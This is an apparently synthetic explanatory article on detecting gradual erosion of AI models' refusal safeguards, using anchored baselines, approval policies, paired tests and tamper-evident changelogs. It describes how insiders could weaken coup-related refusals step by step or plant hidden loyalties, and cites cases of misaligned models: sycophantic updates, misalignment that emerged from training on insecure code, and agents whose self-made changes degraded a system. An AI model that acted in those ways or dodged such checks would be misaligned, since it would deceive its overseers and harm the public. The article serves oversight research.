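# Testing AI safeguards against a fixed original baseline and keeping tamper-evident records of changes

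## How safeguards can weaken one update at a time

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to work as general-purpose assistants and to refuse some requests. For example, an assistant may explain how vaccines work but should not help anyone design a pathogen. A safeguard here is a trained disposition or a written rule that makes a model decline or limit harmful help. Harmful help includes helping someone seize power illegitimately, and a developer's own leaders might one day have a reason to want that refusal removed.

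Developers replace their models many times a year. Each replacement can strengthen the safeguards, weaken them a little or leave them unchanged, and small losses can add up to a large one that nobody approved as a whole. This is called cumulative erosion. Developers or outside auditors can expose it by testing every new model against both the model it replaces and an original baseline (a model, a set of test results or a rule text that they froze at the start). Developers can also expose it by publishing a record of every change to their models and rules, in a form that nobody can later alter without detection.

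### How a model gets its safeguards

The network first learns language, facts and skills from a huge body of text, but it doesn't learn to refuse anything reliably. It learns that in a second stage, called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The outcome also depends on how engineers weight these signals, since giving more weight to pleasing users leaves relatively less for the others.

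A model's trained safeguards are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights contain no "refuse" instruction that someone could look up after an update to confirm it survived. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that changing the weights can alter behaviour anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update.

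A model specification, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, guides training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target that staff train towards and evaluate against. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's equivalent a direct role in training the company's model, Claude, and expect to revise it. The system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, is a further layer outside the model's weights. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, has noted that these prompts can change rapidly. Anthropic publishes its own, while other labs keep theirs private.

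### How often models change, and who can change them

According to the entries in OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released eight general-purpose models to software developers between 9 July and 26 October 2026: three in the GPT-5.6 family, three in GPT-6 and two in GPT-6.1. Google, which publishes a document called a model card with each model, moved at a similar pace. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) appeared in July, August and September. The first of these cards describes a model that builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each later card describes one that builds on the version before it.

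Those releases had new names, but OpenAI also offers "chat-latest", a name that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently runs. OpenAI swapped the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026. Each entry in the list includes a date and a warning that more swaps will follow, but does not describe how the new model behaves differently.

For years, researchers have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers had dropped from 84% to 51%. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user slid into conspiratorial or delusional thinking. When they retested one endpoint (the address through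 which other programs reach a model) two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, found an improvement. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice during the study, and the last version attempted such persuasion about 50 percentage points less often in categories such as committing physical violence. Updates can therefore improve safeguards, but someone who knows only the model's name cannot tell whether the last update strengthened or weakened them.

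Research staff choose the training data and the reward signals. Anyone with write access to the weights can train them further, and customers often do this to their own copies for uses such as legal research or medical triage. Changing a system prompt takes only hours, and OpenAI once rewrote ChatGPT's late on a Sunday night to contain a faulty update. Managers decide on release, and they can overrule doubts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off before that update launched, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it.

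Change control is the set of rules on who may change something, what they must test first and what they must record. OpenAI has some of these rules for its Model Spec. Any employee can propose an edit, and a group drawn from across the company's departments approves the final text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's document does not settle who is in charge of amendments or who has to approve them, but also argues that it is far too early to make the text hard to amend. Both points seem right, but they are in tension, because a young document needs frequent revision and a bad change is easier to miss among many others.

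### Why someone in control might want weaker refusals

Seizing a state has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, so enough refusals could stop the attempt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people. A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might then need very few human supporters. Forethought's proposed remedies include a rule in every model specification against assisting coups. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

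But Anthropic trains Claude, and a model's refusals can constrain its developer only as long as the developer keeps training the model to refuse. The same is true at every other company. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends on the way to taking power. It responds that no single person can remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that others become harder to drop once a company has implemented them well and argued for them convincingly.

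That answer works best when someone tries to remove a safeguard openly. If an executive ordered staff to delete the rule against helping with coups, the staff would know exactly what they were deleting. A series of smaller updates avoids that confrontation. One might cut needless refusals on questions about emergency powers, another might let government customers draft orders more easily, and a third might drop a question about legal authority because customers found it insulting. Each update is defensible, and staff, users and auditors who look at them one at a time would find little to object to.

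In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical constraints, but management persuades everyone that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will therefore carry out unethical but legal instructions, which could later include planting a secret loyalty in the next generation of models. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when management makes this argument.

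All of this is hypothetical, and Forethought wrote it about systems far more capable than those of early 2025. It is also fair to object that whoever controls training could build a separate, unguarded model in private instead of changing the public one. Anthropic already has some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution, which it wrote for its general-access models. No test of a public model would catch a private one, which is a reason to test internal models in the same way. But a plotter could still have a reason to weaken the public model gradually. Two of Forethought's three risk factors depend on AI systems working inside governments and militaries, and a plotter who needs those systems to comply has to change the models those institutions use.

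### The same erosion with nobody to blame

Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with several separate improvements, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's pre-release tests had mostly looked good because none of them tracked flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

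Here the small changes were combined in a single update, and the result was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. The same changes might have drawn no attention if they had been spread over a year of releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a less obvious case from June 2025. The company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of responses.

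Kaplan cites laboratory experiments in which further training had unintended side effects. Qi and colleagues found that training a model further on entirely harmless data weakened its safety training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then asserted, in response to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

### Ten updates that all pass

A toy example shows how a sensible release rule can allow all this. A developer runs the same test battery, a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules, on successive versions of a model. The battery contains 100 harmful requests, and the first model refuses 98 of them. Under the release rule, a new model may refuse at most three fewer requests than the one before it. This allowance is called the tolerance margin, and some margin is reasonable because scores vary a little from run to run. Suppose that each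 new model refuses two fewer requests than the last.

| Model | Refusals out of 100 | Loss against the previous model | Loss against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | – | – |
| After update 1 | 96 | 2 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| After update 2 | 94 | 2 (passes) | 4 (fails) |
| After update 5 | 88 | 2 (passes) | 10 (fails) |
| After update 10 | 78 | 2 (passes) | 20 (fails) |

All ten updates satisfy the rule, and nobody misreported a score. The tenth refuses 78 requests, so the number of harmful requests it helps with has risen from 2 to 22.

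The third column is a previous-version comparison, which tests a new version against the one it replaces. The fourth is an anchored comparison, which tests it against the original baseline. With the same margin of three, the anchored comparison fails at the second update, when the total loss is only four. A developer needs both comparisons, because if a model had earlier improved on the baseline, a sudden drop of five would show up in the third column but might not show up in the fourth.

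Published safety results often take the form of the third column. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* compares that model with Gemini 3 Flash and reports a fall of 3.9 points on an automated test of unsafe text answers, where lower is better. The company later compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.6, reported a rise of 1.17 points on its text test and a small improvement across other languages, and judged the two models similar overall. That judgement may well be right, because staff read the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or nothing egregious. But the company had also improved its tests, and it warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A reader therefore cannot find the total change in question by adding up the steps from Gemini 3 Flash onwards.

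### When the rules change along with the model

An anchored comparison still depends on someone's judgment of which answers are right. In the toy example, suppose the developer revises its model specification after the tenth update, and the 20 requests the model has stopped refusing now count as legitimate. The tenth model is right to refuse 78 requests and help with 20, so it scores 98 out of 100, the same as the first model scored under the old rules. If the first model is retested under the new rules, it scores 78, because it refuses 20 requests that it should now help with. The scores no longer show the erosion, and the original model appears to be worse than the tenth.

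OpenAI's ordinary practice includes a milder version of this. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. It has also published a chart of how well its successive models comply with the Spec, and notes that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer policies.

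Revising rules can be justified, since a model that refuses too much is a worse product and sometimes a less safe one. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", aiming to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. A test battery that only counts refusals could count such a change as a loss even if no one got more dangerous help. A failed comparison with the original baseline is therefore a reason to investigate, and an outsider doing so needs the original rule text, the new text, and the dates and reasons for each change in between.

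A changelog can supply these. It is a dated list of what changed between versions, ideally with reasons. In the toy example, it would have an entry for the day the developer reclassified 20 kinds of request, and readers could judge the stated reason. They could also see whether the rule changed before the model's behaviour did or only afterwards, which would be difficult to justify.

The developer normally keeps the changelog, but the people who run the developer might be the ones weakening the safeguards. If the changelog is an ordinary web page, someone could easily delete the entry on the 20 requests, backdate it so that the rule seems to come first, or replace the original rule text and the first model's score. A reader a year later would find a consistent history. With a tamper-evident log, outsiders keep a fingerprint of the record, which is a short code computed from its contents.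 Anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint can detect a later alteration or deletion.

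## What theory and simulation say about the choice of baseline

In the toy example, every update lost two refusals and restored none, so ten updates lost twenty. A real update can make a model refuse some requests it used to answer and answer some it used to refuse, and the next update can reverse part of that. The size of each step is therefore a weaker guide to the total loss than it was in the toy example.

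### How far ten small steps can go

A simple way to measure one step comes from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed language-model systems. An evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same requests and records what each does with every request: answers it, declines, passes it to a person or authorises an action. The drift statistic is the share of requests on which the two outcomes differ:

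D(t, t+1) = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's expected traffic, and gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives. D doesn't show whether the new version refuses more or less often. A model that now refuses three more harmful requests in a hundred scores 3%, and so does one that refuses three fewer. D also doesn't measure the content of answers. If both versions help someone plan the takeover of a broadcaster, D is zero even if the new one does it far more competently. Abbas and colleagues treat a nonzero D as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, and they want evaluators to score the answers as well.

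They define the statistic for consecutive versions, but it works for any pair. It also obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points. If version 0 and version 10 treat a request differently, at least one of the ten updates must have changed the outcome for that request. So

D(0,10) ≤ D(0,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(9,10)

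If each of ten updates changes 3% of outcomes, version 10 differs from version 0 on at most 30% of them. The difference is 30% if every update changes different outcomes, and 0% if every second update undoes the one before it. Even if a developer honestly publishes the size of all ten changes, outsiders can tell only that the total difference is somewhere between 0% and 30%. Comparing version 10 directly with version 0 measures it.

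The share of requests on which two versions disagree is also the most that accuracy can fall from one to the other, because where they give the same output, both are right or both are wrong. Balachandran (2026) uses this bound in *Pay Only for Disagreement* to build a method for approving updates. Ten updates that each change 3% of outputs could lower the rate of correct refusals by up to 30 percentage points, but they could also leave it unchanged or raise it.

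Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, compared the sum of the changes from successive updates with the total change from the original model. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, four updates in a row: medical questions, legal questions, a rule for labelling news, and a set of edited facts. The training method kept each new model close to its predecessor. For each update, they declared which inputs it should change, then counted changed multiple-choice answers on all other inputs. On Qwen, the statistical upper limits for the four updates summed to 12.0%. Comparing the last model directly with the original gave an upper limit of 5.2% and a measured difference of 4.3%. For Llama, the three figures were 17.6%, 6.8% and 5.8%.

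Adding up the steps thus overstated the change about threefold. With ordinary training, however, the measured totals still reached 19.0% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama, and when the updates were applied in a different order, the difference on Qwen peaked at 56.3%. These figures are for multiple-choice answers. Refusals seem to change less. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update alone changed 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions, and running the same model in different batches changed 0.3–1.0%. So 3% per update is probably a high estimate for a narrow update unrelated to safeguards.

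### Bio-creep, from drugs to software

The same problem occurs in drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment passes, becomes the standard for the next trial, and so allows a slightly worse one to pass. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the old one's effect. Under that rule, three successive drugs could each keep half of their predecessor's effect, leaving an eighth of the original. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends what amounts to an anchored comparison, with the margin tied at least partly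 to the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparison drug.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether software updates would creep in the same way. The US drug regulator had just proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates under a procedure agreed in advance, and updating software is much faster and easier than changing a drug. Their simulated manufacturer could propose any change, including harmful ones, and adapt its proposals to earlier decisions. They allowed for this behavior because drug makers have changed products to extend patents, or to make competitors compare themselves with a product that kept changing.

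The software in their simulations sorts patients into ill and healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is an acceptable replacement for an old one if it meets two conditions, where m is the score on a measure and ε is the tolerance margin:

- m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε on every measure
- m(new) > m(old) on at least one measure

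Version B can be an acceptable replacement for A, and C for B, even though C is an unacceptable replacement for A. A margin of zero would in theory prevent this by not allowing any measure to fall, but it would also block an update that greatly improves one measure and slightly worsens another.

A zero margin does not help much with noisy scores either. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that beats the current version on the same 40 problems. This rule permitted no loss, but a rewrite that won by luck still became the baseline for the next comparison. When no large improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13–21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of those changes brought no gain on fresh problems, and the most fragile agent ended 4.9 points worse.

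### A deterioration that every step allows

In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, updates alternate between lowering one measure and lowering another. With a margin of 5 points, the first update loses 2.5 points on measure A and gains 1.25 on measure B. The second loses 2.5 on B and gains 1.25 on A, and the pattern repeats. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, because a loss of 2.5 is within the margin. But every two updates leave both measures 1.25 points lower. After 40 updates, each measure has lost 25 points, even though every update passed its comparison with the previous version.

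The table shows the anchored comparison of each version with the original, assuming perfectly accurate scores.

| After update | A against original | B against original | Full definition | Margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 | passes | passes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | fails | passes |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | fails | passes |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | fails | passes |
| 5 | −5 | −1.25 | fails | passes |
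| 6 | −3.75 | −3.75 | fails | passes |
| 7 | −6.25 | −2.5 | fails | fails |
| 8 | −5 | −5 | fails | passes |

Under the full definition, the comparison fails at the second update, when the new version is no better than the original on either measure. With the margin alone, the fifth update still passes because its loss on A is exactly the 5 points allowed, and the first failure comes at the seventh. The eighth passes again because both measures are exactly at the limit. A developer who applied only the margin and ran the anchored comparison on every second release could miss the problem until the tenth.

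The margin-only column is more relevant to safeguards. The release rule in the toy example allowed a margin and did not require improvement, and a developer whose new model is mainly faster or cheaper is unlikely to require that it also refuse better than the original. Without that requirement, comparing each version with the previous one permits even faster erosion, because every measure can decline by up to a full margin at every update.

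### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. Blind approves every proposed change, and Fixed keeps the first model forever. Reset compares each proposal with the last approved version, while Baseline compares it with the first model. BAC and BABR compare it with every version approved so far.

BAC ("bad approval count") keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. BAC runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") is more lenient toward a developer who makes real progress. Testing uses up an allowance for error, and each version that proves superior to the last benchmark restores some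 of it.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. Specificity was within half a point in every case.

| Policy | Proposals steadily worsen: final | Proposals improve, then alternate: final | Each proposal much better: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | – | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
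| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

The first column of results covers the alternating deterioration just described. Reset ended about seven points below the starting model on both measures, even though it approved only about nine updates in 200 rounds. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update and then allowed no further decline, roughly as the hand calculation predicts. Feng and colleagues left Blind out because it always ends with a useless classifier.

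The second simulation shows the weakness of relying on an anchored comparison alone, which protects the starting level of performance but not later gains. Proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time until round 100. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and its average sensitivity was 76.6%, against 76.2% for approving everything. It did little better because the first model was poor, at 69.7%. Once the software had reached 80%, a new version could lose almost ten points and still beat the original on both measures.

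Reset did best in that simulation, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR, which test at stricter error levels. Reset probably did so well because the bad proposals were worse on every measure, so they could not meet the requirement to improve at least one. If the test had only required proposals to stay within a margin, the same decline might well have passed in small steps. Still, the result suggests that neither choice of baseline is safe in general, since Reset fails when small gains mask losses and Baseline fails when a system has improved on the original and could lose those gains.

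### Comparing with every approved version

BAC and BABR avoid both failures, and the reason is clearest with a single measure and a margin alone. A new version then has to score no more than ε below the best score of any approved version:

s(new) ≥ max(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) − ε

Under this rule, a new version can score no more than one margin below the best earlier version. The original is one of those earlier versions, so gradual losses can never take the score more than one margin below where it started. Each new best score also raises the lowest acceptable score. Comparing each version only with the previous one would permit a total loss of n margins after n updates. In the toy example, the lowest acceptable score would start at 95 refusals and rise to 97 if a later model refused all 100 requests.

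BAC's main drawback is delay. In the simulation with large improvements, each proposal was four points better than the version in use, and every policy except Fixed finished within 0.2 points of the others. But BAC improved more slowly, so its average over the 20 rounds was almost two points below Reset's and almost four below Blind's. In another simulation, a developer retrained the same model on growing data for 40 rounds. BAC approved about two updates, Reset three or four, and Baseline 21. All of them ended with a sensitivity of about 95–96%, but average sensitivity over the rounds was 82.5% for BAC, 84.0% for Reset and 92.2% for Blind.

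Feng and colleagues also concede that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful updates. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

Comparing each update with the previous version can allow large losses to accumulate even when every verdict is correct. Balachandran shows that giving each successive test a smaller share of one overall allowance for error makes it highly probable that no verdict in the whole sequence is false. But a verdict of "safe" means only that the loss from that update is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 3 points, ten correct verdicts still permit a total loss of almost 30 points.

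Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, compares each proposed change with two baselines. The change must beat the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective, and it must stay within a margin of a fixed reference on every protected capability. This seems a good fit for AI models, because a developer can keep improving the product while testing its safeguards against the same fixed reference.

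Lonkar also deals with the day when the reference itself becomes outdated. Before replacing it, the developer runs a "bridge test" of the new reference against the old one, with a limit ρ on the permitted loss. After K replacements, the total loss against the very first reference is at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

With a margin of 3 points and three replacements at 1 point each, the worst case is 6 points. The formula requires the same measure and the same kind of requests throughout. It also shows that someone could defeat the scheme by replacing the reference at every release, which turns the anchored comparison back into a comparison with the previous version.

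But Lonkar's protected capabilities have the same weakness as the Baseline policy. If safeguards improve after the start, nothing protects the improvement until the developer raises the reference. For example, after the Gemini update that sharply cut attempts at harmful persuasion, a developer could lose nearly all of that gain and still match the original model.

A practical compromise is to compare the current version of each safeguard with the original, the previous version, and the best version so far. This captures most of what BAC does, without requiring a test against every old model. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the best version so far may set the bar too high. The original doesn't have this problem because nobody picked it for its score.

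### What carries over to refusals

Sensitivity in the medical simulations corresponds closely to the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and specificity to the share of legitimate requests that it answers. A developer needs both figures because it is easy to improve either one by worsening the other. For example, a model that refuses nothing answers every legitimate request, but it also answers every harmful one.

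*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports an experiment in which that kind of trade happened. AI agents adjusted a credit-screening system meant to flag problem cases. With a gate that checked each change before admission, the system missed about 1.9% of the cases it should have flagged, as few as an ideal repair would. Without the gate, the same agents admitted 309 changes that increased the true error. In one condition, the system ended up missing 79.7% of cases on average. Its false-alarm rate looked perfect because it had largely stopped flagging cases, so monitoring that rate alone would not have revealed the failure.

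Erosion of safeguards, however, would probably be a steady trade in one direction rather than the alternating pattern, with each update making the model a little more helpful on legitimate requests and a little less reliable on harmful ones. Suppose that each update loses 2.5 points of harmful requests refused and gains 1.25 points of legitimate requests answered, again with a margin of 5. Every comparison with the previous version passes, but an anchored comparison fails at the third update, when the total loss reaches 7.5 points. Requiring improvement on at least one measure doesn't help here, because the model does answer more legitimate requests than the original. Detection therefore depends on the margin for harmful requests, which should be tight.

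It should also apply to each important category separately. Usama and Qadir trained one update to Qwen that changed only 5.3% of answers outside its declared area but rewrote about 90% of the answers in one category. Requests for help with seizing power might make up a small part of a general test battery, so a model could start complying with nearly all of them while the average barely changed.

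The medical results from Feng and colleagues mostly assume a constant patient population, and the equivalent assumption is less likely to hold for AI models. When they let the ranking of versions change over time, BAC approved models that looked good when tested but turned out worse. Its final specificity was 63.2%, whereas keeping the first model would have given 77.2%. People who misuse chatbots change their methods, so the ranking of two models' safeguards could change too. A fixed test battery would not show this, because its requests never change.

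The other assumption is that everyone agrees on what a correct output is. Medicine usually has a reference standard, though Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer that is judged against a doctor's diagnosis, which can vary between doctors. For refusals, the standard is the developer's own rules, which the developer can rewrite. The arithmetic of baselines holds in both fields, but the approval rates and percentages from the medical simulations are not forecasts for language models.

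### Whether a baseline preserves the original's mistakes

The most serious objection to an anchored comparison is that the original model was wrong about some things. Suppose it refused to discuss medication doses with nurses, or to explain to history students how past coups had succeeded. If the test battery counts those refusals as correct, every later model that fixes the mistake will score worse. The developer then has to keep the mistake or ignore failed comparisons until nobody takes them seriously. Comparing with every approved version makes this worse, because a corrected model then fails against each version that shares the mistake. Lonkar acknowledges that the bridge-test formula does not prove the first reference is a good one.

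Scoring the two kinds of error separately partly solves this problem. If the battery lists the nurse's question as a legitimate request, answering it counts as a gain, and no margin on harmful requests applies. This works only where people agree that the refusal was a mistake. Where they disagree, or where the original battery put the request on the wrong list, someone has to change the test.

In the scheme that Usama and Qadir propose, a developer openly declares before training which requests an update is supposed to affect, and publishes a fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can change it afterwards. Only changes to other responses count against the update. A developer who wants to fix the medication problem would declare questions about doses and could then change those answers freely. If the same update also weakened refusals about surveillance or election fraud, the comparison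 would show it.

Such spillover is common. When Usama and Qadir used ordinary training to make narrow updates on a subject or a labelling rule, only about 7–36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared area. The changes outside it were often hard to see in the scores. For the medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 points, although 7–13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

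The scheme has limits that matter for safeguards. A declaration that covers every request can never fail, so the developer should also report what share of traffic the declared area covers. The guarantees apply only to outputs that reduce to a clear decision. In open-ended chat, running an unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of its responses, so no update could pass. A declaration is also no evidence that the intended change is good. Someone who wanted a model to assist with a coup could declare "questions about emergency powers" and weaken the model's refusals there. But they would have to put that area in writing before training began, and staff and auditors with access to the declaration would know which answers to read first.

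## How small a change a fixed test battery can detect

The examples so far have mostly treated scores as exact, but real scores vary because a language model picks each word partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In the toy example, the first update turned two refusals into answers and no answers into refusals. Even if both models were equally likely to refuse, two changes would go in the same direction half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. Six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, which is below the 5% false alarm rate that researchers usually accept. By the third update, the toy model has lost six of the original's refusals, but it never loses more than two in a single update. On the same 100 requests, an anchored comparison can therefore distinguish this erosion from chance after three updates, but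 a previous-version comparison never can.

How soon a real battery could detect a change depends on the battery's size and noise. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, measured this in October 2026 by training known amounts of harm into two small models and testing how much of it a battery could detect.

### Known doses of bad advice

The test questions start from stems, which are single questions meant to bring out one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. A separate language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem. The self-interest battery has 30 stems that test whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. The oversight battery has 30 stems that test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without paraphrases. An AI judge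 model labels each reply as aligned or not, and a hedge counts as not aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

In a trial run, a model trained on harmful advice moved by only 2.6 points across seven dispositions combined, well within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan therefore scores the batteries separately. Kaplan then wrote new stems for the main experiments, because a disposition picked for its large shift in one run will tend to shift less in the next.

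The two models are Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan trained copies of each on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. With reasoning on, the Qwen copy trained only on harmful advice gave aligned answers to 84.5% of the self-interest questions, against 96.6% for the copy trained only on correct advice, a drop of 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). Refusals of harmful requests fell from 79% to 62%.

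Comparing the two trained copies isolates the effect of the harmful answers. But a developer's original baseline would be the model before any of this training, and compared with that model, even the copies trained on correct advice refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate was 19 points lower for Llama and 31 points lower for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and labels them exploratory, but training on correct advice is the closest thing in the study to an ordinary product update. A comparison that used the retrained copy as its baseline would miss this loss entirely.

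### Where the noise comes from

Every model answered every question twice. The null test compares the two sets of answers from the same model. Their true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 configurations, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

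A null test can also catch faulty software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a study of ways to run models more efficiently, included a condition that mathematically could not change the model's answers. During development, that condition exposed two defects in the test code that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

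In the drift experiments, the models' own randomness caused 73–96% of the variability in a self-interest comparison. The judge model caused only 2–16%, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision far more than using a better judge would.

Kaplan measured how often one judge disagrees with itself, while Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how far judges disagree with one another. Their results seem to conflict but can both hold. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular answers added 16.7%. In the applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70%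 smaller than the corrected ones. A battery with a single judge gives repeatable results, but they might differ with another judge. The judge is therefore part of the original baseline, and a developer who replaces it has to rescore the old answers with the new judge.

Keeping the same judge doesn't remove its errors completely, though. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from this relation:

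judged failure rate = f + (t − f) × true failure rate

Here t is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f is the share of good answers that it flags wrongly. If both stay the same across two versions, the difference between the versions' judged rates is the true change multiplied by (t − f). The judge then can't create drift, but it can make real drift look smaller. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice flagged 77% of known harmful answers and no correct ones, so a true rise of 10 points would show up as 7.7. But if a new model words its harmful answers more smoothly, the judge may miss more of them, and the model will seem to have improved. *Noisy but Valid* recommends having people label a small sample to estimate t and f, and it would be sensible to repeat this for each major version.

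### Asking both versions the same questions

A paired comparison gives both versions the same questions and looks at the difference on each one. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a benchmark with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. If an evaluator compares only the two averages, the models must differ by 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to 2–4.

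The gain can be much larger for subtle changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 study of models trained on insecure code, reports an effect of 0.50 standard deviations when it compares training data prompt by prompt, and 0.08 when it treats the same measurements as two separate samples.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, derives the smallest effect that a paired test can detect. Questions on which both versions succeed or both fail carry no information about which is better. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree, and n is the number of independent questions, then

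minimum detectable drift ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

This d is the drift statistic D from the previous section, so over several updates it can be no larger than the sum of its values for the individual updates. This is a general reason to prefer the anchored comparison for detecting slow erosion. Suppose each update makes a model answer 4% of harmful requests that it used to refuse, and refuse 2% that it used to answer, for a net loss of 2 points. On 400 requests, the detection limit for one update is 3.4 points, so the loss will usually go unnoticed. After four updates, the loss has grown fourfold to 8 points. The limit has at most doubled, to 6.9 points, because the first and last versions disagree on at most 24% of requests.

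### What thirty stems can detect

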